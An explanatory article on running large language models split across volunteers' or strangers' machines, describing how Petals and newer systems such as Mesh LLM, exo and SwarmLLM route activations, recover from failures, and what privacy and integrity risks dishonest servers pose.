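# Running large language models across volunteer or untrusted machines: privacy and integrity

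## What does it mean to split a language model across other people's machines?

The largest language models that anyone may download need far more memory than a home computer has. One way to run them anyway is to pool computers over the internet. Each machine holds a few consecutive layers of the model, and a user's request passes from one machine to the next until it has gone through every layer. The best documented system of this kind is Petals, which researchers from Yandex, Hugging Face and several universities introduced in 2022. In *Prompt Inversion Attack against Collaborative Inference of Large Language Models*, Qu, Zhou and colleagues (2025) compare such pools to BitTorrent, the file-sharing network, because people use other people's hardware and can lend their own in return.

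Using someone's hardware in this way also means trusting its owner, who is usually a stranger. Each machine along the route works on numbers derived from the user's text, and its owner can copy those numbers or change them before sending them on. Following one prompt through a model on a single computer helps show what these numbers are.

### From a prompt to the next token

*Prompt Inference Attack on Distributed Large Language Model Inference Frameworks* (Luo, Yu and Xiao, 2025) uses the phrase "It is in the spirit" as an example. A tokenizer first cuts the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and replaces each with its number in a fixed vocabulary. In GPT-2, an early OpenAI model with a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens, the phrase becomes 1026, 318, 287, 262, 4437. The model then uses an embedding table to replace each token number with a vector, here a list of 1,280 numbers.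 The same token always gets the same vector, whatever tokens surround it.

The five vectors enter a stack of transformer blocks, also called layers. Each block begins with an attention step, which lets each position use information from earlier positions. The block computes a query, a key and a value from every vector, compares each position's query with the keys at that position and all earlier ones, and mixes the corresponding values according to how well each key matches the query. A feed-forward network then transforms the vector at each position separately. The block outputs five new vectors of the same length, called activations or hidden states, which the next block takes as input.

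Luo and colleagues write the activation at position *i* after *m* blocks as a function of the first *i* embedding vectors, *f*(*b*₁, …, *bᵢ*). So the first activation depends only on "It", and the fifth depends on the whole phrase. After the last block, the output layer uses only the vector at the final position to score every token in the vocabulary. The program picks the next token from these scores, appends it to the text and runs the model again.

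Since a position never looks ahead, the keys and values of earlier tokens stay the same, and the machine can keep them in an attention cache (often "KV cache") instead of recomputing the entire text for every new token. Generation therefore has two phases, as *Characterizing Communication Patterns in Distributed Large Language Model Inference* (Xu, Kandadi Suresh and colleagues, 2025) describes: a prefill phase, in which the model processes all the prompt's tokens together and fills the cache, and a decoding phase, in which it handles one new token per step. *Distributed Inference and Fine-tuning of Large Language Models Over The Internet* (Borzunov, Ryabinin and colleagues, 2023), the second of the two main Petals papers, reports that the cache for a text of 2,048 tokens takes up 9.6 GB in OPT-175B, an open model with 96 blocks.

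### Why the model does not fit, and three ways out

BLOOM-176B, released by the BigScience research project in 2022, has 176 billion parameters, the numbers set during training that make up the model. At 16 bits (two bytes) each, they fill 352 GB. A graphics processor, or GPU, the kind of chip that runs such models at a useful speed, has much less memory than that. *TD-Pipe* (2025) lists 24 GB for NVIDIA's 4090, a high-end gaming card, and many home cards have 8 GB. *PETALS* (Borzunov, Baranchuk and colleagues, 2022), the first paper on the Petals system, calculates that storing the parameters on machines with 8 GB each would take 44 machines. Storing them at 8 bits reduces this to 22 and hardly affects quality (BLOOM averaged 70.3% on three standard tests at 8 bits and 70.1% at 16). The real number would be somewhat higher, since the attention cache also needs memory on the same cards.

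Memory is a much bigger obstacle than arithmetic. An RTX 3070, which has 8 GB of memory, could do the calculations for one BLOOM token in under a second if it could hold the model.

Offloading avoids this problem on the user's own computer. The parameters sit in ordinary RAM or on a solid-state drive, and the program copies them to the GPU about a layer at a time, just before it needs them. Every new token needs every layer, so the program must copy the whole model for each token. At 8 bits per parameter, BLOOM takes up 176 GB. Even if the GPU computes instantly, copying that from RAM over a link that carries at best 256 gigabits per second takes 176 × 8 / 256 = 5.5 seconds per token, and copying it from the fastest drives takes 22 seconds. Borzunov and colleagues (2023) measured real offloading software and found that BLOOM needed about 20 seconds per token on an A100, a data-centre card,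 and about 23 on a gaming card. Offloading is much more efficient in bulk, because the program can copy the parameters once for many texts, but that is little help to someone waiting for a reply. Its great advantage for privacy is that the prompt never leaves the user's computer.

With a hosted API, a company runs the model on its own hardware and users send their prompts over the internet. This is fast and takes almost no effort. The first Petals paper criticizes APIs because they usually don't let researchers see a model's internal states or change how it runs, and because the price can rule out some projects. The company also receives the prompt as plain text, but users are dealing with a single known company and can decide whether to trust it.

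In pooling, the parameters stay on their machines and activations are sent between them. In Petals, a server is a machine that holds some consecutive blocks of the model and computes them for others, and the client is the user's machine. The servers currently offering blocks of a model form a swarm, and for each request the client picks a chain of servers that together hold every block. The client keeps the embedding table and the output layer, which in BLOOM account for 3.6 billion parameters, about 2% of the model.

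Servers send each other little data. BLOOM's activations have 14,336 numbers per token, or about 29 kilobytes at 16 bits. If 22 servers each send their output directly to the next, the transfers for one token total less than a megabyte, whereas offloading moves 176 gigabytes. This is why a chain of home computers can generate tokens faster than a single one. Petals ran BLOOM on consumer GPUs at roughly one token per second.

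### Whole layers or slices of layers

In pipeline parallelism, each machine holds one or more whole layers. Data centres often use another method, tensor parallelism, in which every machine holds a slice of every layer. The machines all work on the same layer at the same time and must add up their partial results before any of them can continue.

The need to add up partial results rules out tensor parallelism for volunteers. Mirzaei and Mitra (2026), in *Characterizing Parallelism Strategies in LLM Inference*, count two such synchronisations per layer for every generated token, one after the attention step and one after the feed-forward network. BLOOM has 70 layers, so it needs 140 rounds per token. A pipeline of 22 servers needs 23 transfers, including those from and to the client. If each exchange takes 50 milliseconds, a plausible delay between distant homes, tensor parallelism would spend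 seven seconds per token just waiting, and the pipeline a little over one.

The volume of data differs as well. Xu and colleagues derived formulas for it and checked them against measurements of vLLM, a widely used program for serving models. For *n* GPUs, a model of *L* layers, activations of *h* numbers at *b* bytes each, and *S* token positions to process, they come to

- tensor parallelism: (2*L* + 1) × *S* × *h* × *b* × 2(*n* − 1)/*n*, plus a smaller term for the output layer
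- pipeline parallelism: 2(*n* − 1) × *S* × *h* × *b*

For a model with *L* layers on *n* GPUs, tensor parallelism sends (2*L* + 1)/*n* times as much data as pipeline parallelism. For Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model with 32 layers, that is about 16 times as much on four GPUs. This ratio shrinks as the pipeline gets longer, so over many machines the number of communication rounds matters more than the volume of data.

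This overhead is tolerable inside a data centre, where the GPUs are close together and connected by special links such as NVLink. Even there, Mirzaei and Mitra found that communication can take 30–40% of the time needed to generate a token under tensor parallelism. *FlexPipe* (2025) judges tensor parallelism impractical on ordinary networks, and *PipeMax* (2026) calls pipeline parallelism the natural alternative for GPU servers without fast interconnects.

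Pipelines leave machines idle because a server can do nothing until activations arrive. Mirzaei and Mitra give the time for *W* pieces of work to pass through *P* stages as (*W* + *P* − 1) times the duration of one stage. With a single user generating a single token, *W* is 1, so each machine in a chain of 22 works for only one twenty-second of the time. This matters less to volunteers whose cards would otherwise be unused than to a data centre that pays for its GPUs by the hour, and requests from other clients can fill the gaps. Pipelines also tolerate uneven hardware, since a weak machine can take fewer layers.

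### Networks in which each machine runs a whole model

Some volunteer networks put a complete copy of the model on each machine instead of splitting it, and each machine answers requests by itself. *Network Edge Inference for Large Language Models* (2026) lists this arrangement as data parallelism. The whole model has to fit on one contributor's machine, which handles the prompt as plain text.

In AI Horde, volunteers run "workers" that fetch jobs from a central service and generate the text or image on their own GPUs. They earn a currency called kudos, which gives their own requests priority. The service removes the user's identity before passing on a job, but the worker still receives the prompt, which may itself identify the user. SillyTavern's *AI Horde*, a help page for a chat program that can connect to the network, warns that a volunteer could modify the worker software to log prompts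 and replies or to return bad replies. It tells users never to send names or email addresses.

In *PlanetServe*, Fang, Hua and colleagues (2025) describe a research prototype that routes each prompt in fragments through other users' machines, so that the machine that answers cannot easily tell who asked. They acknowledge that this protects the sender but not the content, because the machine's owner can access the text once it is in GPU memory, unless the GPU has a trusted execution environment, which is hardware that shuts the owner out. They also worry that an owner could advertise a model of 8 billion parameters but run one of 1.5 billion to save money. *Trust, but verify* (2025) raises the same concern about Gaia, a network where over 1,000 machines may claim to run the same model.

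In a split system, the servers receive activations instead of text. *Federated Attention* (2025) describes activations as essentially encodings of the user's prompt. They keep a casual onlooker from reading the prompt, but attackers can often recover the words from them.

### What can go wrong, and who might cause it

Computer security commonly distinguishes three properties that apply here with little change. Confidentiality means that nobody other than the user learns the prompt or the output. Integrity means that the output is what the named model would have produced from that prompt. Availability means that the user gets an answer within a reasonable time. A system can have any of these without the others. For example, a server that copies every activation but computes its blocks correctly breaks confidentiality while leaving integrity intact. If it skips its calculations and returns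 random numbers, it breaks integrity but preserves confidentiality, at least if its owner keeps no copy of the activations.

Splitting a model makes all three harder to guarantee, because each reply depends on every server in the chain. If each server independently has a 1% chance of dropping out during a reply, a chain of 22 finishes without a failure about 80% of the time, and a chain of 44 about 64%. The risk of including a dishonest server also grows with the length of the chain. If 5% of the servers in a large swarm belong to someone with bad intentions, a randomly chosen chain of 22 includes at least one of them about two times in three.

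An honest-but-curious participant (also called "semi-honest" or "passive" in some papers) computes the assigned blocks correctly and sends on the right activations, but keeps a copy and tries to work out the prompt from it. Qu and colleagues borrow this notion from cryptography and assume it for their attacks. Such a participant is a serious threat to confidentiality because the user receives exactly the output that an honest chain would have given, so no check on that output can reveal the copying.

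A malicious participant may also alter the activations, which steers the text the user receives, or delay them, as Qu and colleagues mention. Altering them attacks integrity, while delaying them attacks availability. The motive may be money rather than hostility towards the user. Borzunov and colleagues pointed out in 2022 that where a network pays for work, an owner may return made-up numbers to collect the reward without running the GPU.

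Participants may also collude by sharing what they receive or coordinating what they send. In an open swarm, one person can do this alone by registering several machines under different names. Qu and colleagues model a single dishonest participant because that is the hardest case for the attacker, who would get more information from more machines. Luo and colleagues assume an attacker who runs both a client and a server, and can therefore send chosen prompts and record which activations reach their server.

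### Why it matters that the weights are public

Strangers can only hold parts of a model if its owner lets them have the parameters. Systems like Petals therefore run open-weight models, which anyone can download, while companies offer their proprietary models through APIs. So an attacker normally has the whole model, including the blocks that other people's servers are running. Qu and colleagues call this the white-box setting and argue that it covers most practical use. They also study a grey-box setting, in which most of the model is still public but the client has adapted it with a small set of private extra parameters, and each server sees only its own share of them.

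The function that computes activations from a prompt is public, so an attacker can guess a prompt, compute its activations and compare them with the ones received. Although activations look like meaningless numbers, they are not encrypted, because encryption depends on a secret key and this function uses none.

Public weights also help honest people, because anyone with enough hardware can run the same blocks on the same input and check a server's answer. The first Petals paper sketched a scheme in which servers put down a deposit and publish a hash (a short fingerprint) of their inputs and outputs. Anyone who has the inputs can redo the calculation and claim the deposit if a trusted third party confirms a mismatch.

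## How does Petals run a model on volunteers' computers?

Petals consists of a server program for volunteers and a client program for users, and one person can run both. Servers only compute blocks. The client does the rest, including turning the prompt into vectors, finding servers and picking each token of the reply. Clients and servers coordinate by publishing information to each other, since no central computer assigns the work.

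The developers built and tested Petals in 2022 and 2023 with the open models of those years, mainly BLOOM and Llama 2. Newer models have long since overtaken these, and the speeds below date from that period. According to the first paper by Borzunov and colleagues, a client needed 12 GB of ordinary memory, mostly for the embedding table, and a 25 Mbit/s connection to use BLOOM. It didn't need a GPU for simple generation. A server needed 16 GB of ordinary memory, a 100 Mbit/s connection and a GPU with at least 8 GB of its own memory.

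### One session from start to finish

When the user submits a prompt, the client opens what Petals calls an inference session.

1. The client looks for a chain of servers that together hold all the blocks, and opens a connection to each of them that lasts for the whole session.
2. It cuts the prompt into tokens and looks up each token's vector in its own copy of the embedding table.
3. It sends these vectors to the first server, which runs them through its blocks in order, stores the keys and values that each block produces, and returns the activations from its last block.
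4. The client keeps a copy of what it sent, passes the returned activations to the next server, and continues like this down the chain.
5. The last server returns the output of the final block. The client applies the output layer to it and picks the next token by whatever method the user has chosen.
6. The client looks up the vector of the new token and sends only that down the same chain, since the servers have cached the rest.

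The last two steps repeat until the reply is complete.

In this original design, all activations return to the client before they go on to the next server. According to the project's release notes (BigScience, *Releases*), version 2.0.0, from July 2023, lets servers send activations directly to each other, which saves time for clients that are far from the servers they use. The client still receives a copy of every server's output so that it can recover from failures. Borzunov and colleagues (2023) suggest that the client and the next server compare hashes in the background to check that they received the same activations. The older arrangement still appears in *Optimizing Resource Allocation for Geographically-Distributed Inference by Large Language Models* (Sun, He and colleagues, 2025), which reports experiments on a modified version of Petals and describes the client as forwarding everything.

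The client does not have to be the user's own computer. The developers also ran a chat website whose web server acted as the client, so visitors sent their text to the site's operator, much as they would with a hosted API.

### Finding a fast chain

A client first has to find out which servers hold which blocks of the model. Petals keeps this information in a distributed hash table, a lookup table that participants store among themselves instead of on a central server. Each server regularly publishes which blocks it holds and how many tokens per second it can process. To estimate its speed, it runs a short benchmark on its GPU and tests its internet connection, then uses the lower result.

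The client measures latency itself by "pinging" servers, which means sending a tiny message and timing the reply. It can then estimate how long one token would take on each possible chain. A server with a round-trip time of *t* seconds that computes *k* blocks at *τ* seconds each adds *t* + *kτ*, and the client sums this over the chain. Sun and colleagues checked the formula against Petals running BLOOM. They found that a server's time grew linearly with the number of blocks and hardly depended on how many other requests the server was handling, provided they all fitted into GPU memory.

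Suppose two servers hold the same ten blocks. One is 20 ms away and needs 8 ms per block, so it adds 100 ms to every token. The other needs only 3 ms per block but is 120 ms away, so it adds 150 ms. The client should choose the first server, even though its GPU is slower. Choosing servers for the whole model is a shortest-path problem. The client solves it with the D* Lite algorithm, which can adjust an existing path when a server leaves instead of starting again.

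According to BigScience, Petals clients before version 2.0.0 did not properly choose nearby and fast servers, and could end up with a slow chain if many servers were far away. Version 2.0.0 also considered the latencies between servers and the memory each had left for attention caches. Fine-tuning, where a client sends many texts at once, uses a separate mode. Hakim and Hasan (2025), in *An Explorative Study on Distributed Computing Techniques in Training and Inference*, call the two modes minimum latency and maximum throughput.

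The client can time its own messages to a server, but it has to trust the server's owner for the GPU speed and, since version 2.0.0, for the latencies to other servers. A server whose owner overstated its speed or understated its latencies would be included in more chains and so receive more users' activations. Users can limit the client to a list of servers they trust, or exclude particular ones. The developers recommend trusted servers or a private swarm for sensitive data, since servers that hold the model's first blocks may be able to recover the prompt.

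### Deciding who holds which blocks

Routing only works if every block is on at least one server. Every token has to pass through every block, so a swarm can only generate text as fast as the block with the lowest throughput allows. Petals therefore adds up the throughput of all the servers that hold each block, and treats the lowest total as the throughput of the swarm.

A new server that has room for *K* blocks looks at every run of *K* consecutive blocks. For each run, it sorts the totals from lowest to highest. It then picks the run with the lowest first number, breaking ties by the second number, then the third, and so on. This rule is in *block selection*, a file in Petals' code.

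For example, suppose a model has six blocks whose totals are 50, 30, 80, 10, 40 and 90 tokens per second. A volunteer's server joins that can hold two blocks and adds 25 tokens per second to each. The fourth block is the bottleneck, and the new server can cover it together with either the third or the fifth. The sorted totals are (10, 80) with the third block and (10, 40) with the fifth, so the server takes the fourth and fifth blocks. Their totals rise to 35 and 65. The second block is now the bottleneck, and the swarm's throughput has risen from 10 to 30 tokens per second.

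Volunteers also leave, often without warning, so each server periodically checks whether it would be more useful elsewhere. It subtracts its own contribution from the totals and applies the same rule again. If another run of blocks looks better, it simulates its move and the moves other servers would make in response, until no server would move again. It moves only if the final throughput is at least 20% higher than the current one. In the six-block example, a server would move only if this raised the throughput from 30 to at least 36.

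The threshold limits how often servers move. A server that moves needs a few minutes to load its new blocks, and every session that was using its old blocks loses the keys and values stored for them. When Borzunov and colleagues tried a threshold of 1%, servers moved too often.

They tested the rule on 206 virtual machines without GPUs, which only simulated holding blocks. Each had a random throughput of up to 100 tokens per second and room for between one and ten of BLOOM's 70 blocks. The number of active machines followed a daily cycle, with 100 to 110 at the peak and 15 to 25 at the lowest point. At an average of 5.5 blocks each, 15 machines have room for about 82 blocks, only slightly more than the 70 in one copy of the model.

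With the full rule, the swarm always kept at least one server for every block, and most of the time its throughput was within 10–15% of the best possible. When servers chose their blocks well on joining but never moved afterwards, throughput held up while machines were arriving but collapsed as they left. When servers picked blocks at random, the swarm could not form a complete chain most of the time. The test shows that the rule copes with volunteers who come and go, but every machine in it reported its throughput honestly. A false figure would mislead other servers as well as clients. If one owner claims an enormous throughput for some blocks, honest servers will choose other blocks instead.

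### When a server disappears

Attention caches speed up generation, but if a server goes offline, the keys and values for its blocks are lost, and another server with the same blocks can't continue without them. Restarting the whole reply may be acceptable for a short text and a few reliable machines. Without caches, any server could be replaced at any moment, but the chain would have to reprocess the entire text for every new token.

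Petals avoids both by keeping a second cache on the client. This holds the activations that the client has sent to each server so far, including the vectors of the prompt. When a server fails, the client

- removes it from its list of usable servers
- finds the fastest replacement for the missing blocks, which may be several servers in a row
- sends the replacement all the stored activations in one go, from which it computes the lost keys and values
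- continues with the token it was working on.

The other servers in the chain keep their caches and don't repeat any work. With BLOOM, after 1,024 tokens the client has to send about 29 megabytes to replace one server. This takes 2.3 seconds at 100 Mbit/s, which noticeably pauses the reply but doesn't lose it.

Borzunov and colleagues compared this method with the two alternatives on a smaller version of BLOOM with 7.1 billion parameters and 30 blocks. They divided the blocks among four older gaming cards (GeForce 1080 Ti) and simulated failures by resetting them at random. The failure rate is the probability that any transfer of activations to the next stage fails. The table gives the average speed in steps (tokens) per second over 50 runs, for a text of 1,024 tokens.

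| Method | No failures | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Restart after each failure | 15.5 | 11.8 | 0.48 | did not finish in an hour |
| No attention cache | 0.89 | 0.89 | 0.89 | 0.89 |
| Petals | 10.7 | 10.7 | 7.76 | 2.17 |

A failure rate of one in a thousand transfers makes generation about 32 times slower if it restarts from the beginning after each failure. Suppose each token takes five transfers, one into each of the four stages and one back to the client. A text of 1,024 tokens then needs 5,120 successful transfers in a row, which has a probability of 0.999^5120, or about 0.6%. The expected number of transfers needed to complete the first unbroken run of *n* is ((1 − *p*)^−*n* − 1)/*p*, where *p* is the failure rate. Here that is about 167,000, roughly 33 times the minimum. Dividing the failure-free speed of 15.5 steps per second by 33 gives 0.47, almost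 exactly what the experiment found.

Petals has less of an advantage on short texts. At 128 tokens and a failure rate of one in a thousand, restarting was slightly faster than Petals (12 steps per second against 10.6), and at one in a hundred, working without a cache was about as fast (3.44 against 3.38). Petals was also slower than ordinary caching when nothing failed, which the developers attribute to a less mature implementation. All four cards were in the same computer, with no limit on bandwidth, so the experiment measures the time spent repeating computation but not the delay of sending old activations over a home connection.

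### Distance matters more than bandwidth

BLOOM's 14,336 numbers per token take up 28 KiB at 16 bits each, which a 100 Mbit/s connection carries in about 2.3 milliseconds. Petals halves this time by compressing activations to 8 bits before sending them, with no noticeable effect on the quality of the text. A round trip between continents, by contrast, can easily take 100 milliseconds, however small the message.

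In a chain of 12 servers where everything passes through the client, each token makes 12 round trips. If each takes 100 milliseconds, the client waits 1.2 seconds. The 24 transfers add only 55 milliseconds of sending time, even without compression. If the servers send directly to each other, the token makes 13 one-way trips of 50 milliseconds, and the wait drops to 0.65 seconds.

The developers' measurements are fairly consistent with this. They divided three A100 cards into 12 virtual servers, ran BLOOM on them, and artificially slowed the network between them. They did these tests before the change to direct sending.

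| Servers | Network | Steps per second | Seconds per token |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 virtual | 1 Gbit/s, under 5 ms | 1.24 | 0.81 |
| 12 virtual | 100 Mbit/s, under 5 ms | 1.24 | 0.81 |
| 12 virtual | 100 Mbit/s, 100 ms | 0.57 | 1.75 |
| 14 real, on two continents | 100–1,000 Mbit/s | 0.83 | 1.20 |

Cutting the bandwidth to a tenth made no difference. Raising the latency to 100 milliseconds added 0.95 seconds per token, or 79 milliseconds per server, which is somewhat less than a full round trip. Sun and colleagues later measured about 0.12 seconds for sending one token's activations between two groups of machines with the same latency and bandwidth. The length of the text also mattered little because of the attention caches. With 2,048 tokens instead of 128, the slowest of the three virtual setups slowed from 0.57 to 0.53 steps per second.

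The 14 real servers are the best evidence of how Petals performed in practice. They were personal and university machines in Europe and North America, with a mix of gaming and workstation cards. Four were behind firewalls, so other machines could reach them only through a relay. Together, they ran the model at 0.83 steps per second, so a 100-token reply took two minutes. That is slow for a chat, but more than four times as fast as offloading could be on ideal hardware. Later versions were faster, with smaller models and stronger compression. In July 2023, BigScience reported up to 5–6 tokens per second for Llama models with 65 and 70 billion parameters on the public swarm.

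These speeds depend on how busy the swarm is. In the first Petals paper, eight clients using the 12 virtual servers at once, with 100 milliseconds of latency, were each only about 20% slower than a client on its own. Sun and colleagues found a much bigger problem when new requests kept arriving. They ran BLOOM on two whole A100s and seven small slices of a third. Requests arrived every ten seconds on average, with 20-token prompts and 64-token replies. For a client far from all the servers, Petals took 6.23 seconds per token. The researchers' own method of placing blocks and choosing chains took 1.92 seconds on the same hardware, and cut the time by 60–80% across their tests.

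Most of the difference came from the wait for the first token. Petals reserves a fixed amount of memory for attention caches and fills the rest with blocks. An A100 therefore held 53 blocks and often had no room for another session's cache, so new requests had to wait until an earlier one finished. Sun and colleagues placed only 41 blocks on each A100, which left room for more sessions. Holding too many blocks can thus make requests wait, and the 2023 load-balancing rule doesn't account for this because it uses only throughput.

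### Training without changing the servers

Users often want to adapt a model to a specific task, such as sorting customer reviews into positive and negative. They usually do this by fine-tuning it, which means training it further on examples. Fine-tuning all of BLOOM's parameters with Adam, a standard training algorithm, would take almost 3 TB of GPU memory. It would also be impossible in a shared swarm, because one user's training would change the model for everyone else.

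Petals instead supports methods that leave the original parameters unchanged and train a small number of extra ones, which stay with the client. In soft prompt tuning, for instance, the client puts a few trainable vectors in front of the embedded text. These vectors work like an instruction but don't have to correspond to actual words. For the review example, the client also trains a small classifier that turns the model's final activations into a verdict.

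For each batch of examples, the client sends the trainable vectors and the text through the chain of servers, applies its classifier to the result and calculates the error in the answers. It then computes the gradient of the error with respect to the final activations, which is how the error would change if each of those numbers changed slightly. The client sends this gradient to the last server, which uses its blocks to calculate the gradient with respect to its own inputs and returns it. The client passes each returned gradient to the preceding server until it has the gradient for its trainable vectors, then adjusts those vectors to reduce the error.

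The servers never update their own parameters, so many clients can train for different tasks on the same servers without affecting each other. Because the activations between servers also reach the client, users can insert their own trainable modules between blocks. Some methods send trained values to the servers, such as extra vectors for the inside of each block, but the servers treat these only as input. Since version 2.0.0, server owners can load ready-made adapters, which are small sets of extra parameters that modify a model, and clients can request one by name.

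Failures are easier to handle in training than in generation. The servers process a whole batch at once and keep no attention cache between requests, so the client can repeat a request that failed. But bandwidth matters much more in training. A batch of 64 texts with 128 tokens each produces about 235 megabytes of activations at every boundary between servers, which take 19 seconds to send at 100 Mbit/s, or half that with compression. On the 12 virtual servers, reducing the bandwidth from 1 Gbit/s to 100 Mbit/s cut the speed of such batches from 180 to about 66 tokens per second, although it had made no difference to generation. Offloading on a single good machine can compete with Petals under these conditions.

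### Servers that fail and servers that lie

Borzunov and colleagues write in the introduction to their 2023 paper that Petals runs models on unreliable devices with "the same correctness guarantees as when running locally". "Unreliable" here means that a device may disconnect. If one does, its replacement holds the same public parameters and receives the same past activations, so it computes the same keys and values, and the reply continues as it would have. The developers tested this by shutting down random servers during generation and training, and confirmed that the outputs and gradients were still correct.

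The guarantee does not cover a server that stays online and returns wrong numbers. The client looks for a replacement server only when a request fails, so it accepts any vector of the right length and uses it for the next step. Comparing hashes doesn't help, because it only checks whether the client and the next server received the same activations, and a dishonest server can send the same false ones to both. An appendix to the paper acknowledges the problem and proposes spot checks and repeated runs as future additions.

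The recovery procedure does not repair such errors either. The client caches whatever the servers return, whether or not it is correct. If the third server in a chain alters its activations and the fourth then goes offline, the client sends the altered activations to the fourth server's replacement, which computes its keys and values from them.

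## Which other systems split models this way, and whom do they trust?

Petals is no longer under active development. Ecosyste.ms, which tracks open-source projects, showed in June 2026 that the code last changed in September 2024 and that the last numbered release, version 2.2.0, came out in September 2023. In the year to October 2025, three people proposed five changes, and nobody merged any of them. Borzunov and colleagues suggested spot checks against dishonest servers in late 2023, but there has been no numbered release since.

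Anyone can still start a server with the code. The project's README, which Ecosyste.ms reproduces, gives the command for hosting part of Llama 3.1 405B, a model more than twice the size of BLOOM. A public swarm can keep working after its developers lose interest, because a model stays usable as long as every block is on at least one server. A monitor page shows which models meet this condition. Kalavai, a company whose software can join the swarm, tells users in its guide *Public Petals Swarm* to look for a green dot in every column and otherwise wait for more volunteers.

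### Newer software

Several newer projects split models in similar ways. exo, from the company exo labs, turns a person's own devices into a cluster. Mesh LLM pools machines into a "mesh," which is much the same as a swarm. SwarmLLM, which its developers still label alpha software, chains together machines whose owners may never have met.

The table gives examples of large runs described by the systems' makers or users. The exo figures come from *exo*, a page of notes from April 2026. The Mesh LLM figures come from *Mesh LLM*, a Hacker News discussion that tionis posted in July 2026. One of the developers answered questions there under the name i386.

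| System | How it divides a model | Large runs reported | Who can join |
|---|---|---|---|
| Petals | consecutive blocks | BLOOM, 176 billion parameters: 0.83 tokens/s on 14 servers | anyone, or an invited group |
| exo | slices of layers, over fast cables | DeepSeek v3.1, 671 billion, on a cluster of Macs | the owner's devices |
| Mesh LLM | consecutive layers, or groups of experts | a Qwen model, 235 billion: 16 tokens/s on two machines | anyone, or holders of an invite token |
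| SwarmLLM | consecutive layers; slices on a fast local network | a 14-billion model on three machines on two continents | anyone, or the owner's devices |

These speeds are weak evidence of which software is better, because the hardware differs so much. i386 used two Mac Studios, with 256 and 128 GB of memory, joined by an ordinary one-gigabit cable with an artificial delay of 5 milliseconds. Few volunteers own such computers. The same pair ran GLM 5.2, another large open model, at about 10 tokens per second after the developers had compressed most of its parameters to 2 bits. SwarmLLM is pitched for models with 70 billion parameters or more, but the run the project highlighted in September 2026 used one a fifth of that size.

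Mesh LLM's developers also had to deal with latency. The program builds on llama.cpp, a popular tool for running models on home computers, which can use other machines through remote procedure calls (RPC). According to the README, the developers cut round trips per token from 558 to 8. They also exclude machines from a chain if a round trip takes more than 80 milliseconds. At that limit, 558 round trips would take about 45 seconds per token, and 8 would take about two thirds of a second. Because machines on different continents will often exceed the limit, an open mesh can still only form chains among machines that are fairly close together.

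### One owner's devices

exo shows what becomes possible when one person owns every machine. It uses remote direct memory access over Thunderbolt 5 cables, which lets one computer read and write another's memory with very little delay. exo labs reports that this cuts latency between devices by 99%. Tensor parallelism, which needs far too many exchanges for volunteers on the internet, then becomes practical. According to the notes on exo, it makes two devices 1.8 times as fast as one, and four devices 3.2 times as fast.

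With exo, the user also owns the servers, so the activations contain nothing the owner doesn't already know, and the owner has no reason to falsify them. In the talk *Frontier AI at Home*, Cheema (2026) presents exo as a way to own one's inference instead of depending on a provider. *Privacy-Aware Split Inference with Speculative Decoding for Large Language Models* (2026) observes that exo and several similar systems are built for speed and efficient use of hardware, and don't treat privacy as a primary goal. That is reasonable as long as all the devices belong to the user. Devices running exo find each other automatically, so on a network shared with flatmates or colleagues it would be sensible to check which machines have joined.

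Gradient's *Parallax*, first released in October 2025, splits a model into a pipeline over computers that can be in different places. Gradient advertises this as building "your own AI cluster anywhere". The code had not changed for three months when the tracking site beam last captured the project's profile. If some of the computers are rented or belong to friends, people other than the user can look inside them. *A Compute Center Anyone Can Join* (Lin and Zhang, 2026) groups Parallax with Petals among the systems that address how to compute over scattered machines, and treats trust between strangers as a separate problem.

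### An invited group

Mesh LLM, like Petals, allows private groups. If a user starts a mesh with a chosen model, the program prints an invite token, and only machines with that token can join. Research institutions can also pool hardware. *OpenTela* (Yao, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) describes a system for serving models on computing clusters built for batch jobs. It aims to keep AI services on infrastructure that their users control.

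Invitation-only groups rely on members knowing who the others are instead of on technical protection. The risk of losing a friendship or a job deters members from copying activations or returning false ones, but the software doesn't prevent them from doing so. Users may also want privacy from people they otherwise trust. A commenter in the Hacker News discussion gave the example of asking a medical question of a model that runs partly on the computers of friends and family.

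Users can also easily misjudge who belongs to the group. Mesh LLM has a "buddy mode" that connects the machines of everyone who types the same mesh name, such as "poker-night", but the program always publishes named meshes in its directory, where strangers can discover them. Kalavai's software prints "Joining private network" while it connects a volunteer's machine to a pool that serves the public Petals swarm. The message presumably refers to the link to Kalavai's pool.

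SwarmLLM has a private mode that restricts a user's requests to a pool of their own devices, but by default it also allows any SwarmLLM machine it finds on the local network. In a student residence or on café Wi-Fi, it could therefore send activations to a neighbour's machine. To exclude these machines, the user has to turn off a separate setting. Even in private mode, the user's own machines continue to compute for strangers in the public swarm.

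### An open swarm

Mesh LLM can split a 32-layer model across two desktop computers. The first runs layers 0 to 15 and sends the activations to the second, which runs layers 16 to 31. If the user owns both computers, nobody else learns anything. But with the same model and split settings, the second computer could belong to a stranger in a public mesh, who can store the activations and controls the calculation of the last 16 layers. The command `serve --auto` finds a public mesh and joins it.

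Authenticated connections don't remove the need to trust the other machines either. McKelvey (2026), in *Mesh LLM*, an article on the website of the networking library iroh, explains that every machine has a public key as its identity and opens an authenticated connection to the others. This stops an eavesdropper on the network from reading the activations and another machine from impersonating the intended one. But the intended machine has to decrypt the activations to compute with them, and a valid key doesn't show whether its owner is trustworthy.

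i386 was frank about this in the discussion. Asked how Mesh LLM handles privacy and whether it has safeguards against altered activations, the developer called both "very tough problems we don't have a good answer for yet" and suggested a private mesh to anyone concerned. A user of the forum Tildes, in a separate discussion of *Mesh LLM*, came to the same view of the public mesh: malicious hosts can read what goes in and poison what comes out.

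In several situations, a machine in a public mesh doesn't even need to work with activations, because it receives text.

- If a model fits on a single machine, Mesh LLM doesn't split it. It can forward the request to another machine that has the model loaded.
- When it does split a model, the README describes the machine with the most GPU memory as the coordinator, which runs the program that handles the request. In Petals, the user's own client does this job.
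- Some models are "mixtures of experts": their blocks contain many alternative feed-forward networks, of which only a few work on each token. For these, Mesh LLM can give every machine the common parts and a selection of experts. Each machine then answers requests alone, so it needs the whole prompt.
- A small model that is uncertain can ask two other machines for a second opinion. The program inserts the faster answer into the model's context, which gives another owner both a view of the request and a chance to influence the reply.

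Splitting large models across machines is only part of what such a program does, so users can't assume that other people's machines receive only activations. Someone using an ordinary chat program wouldn't notice if they received more, because Mesh LLM presents the whole mesh to the chat program as a single local service.

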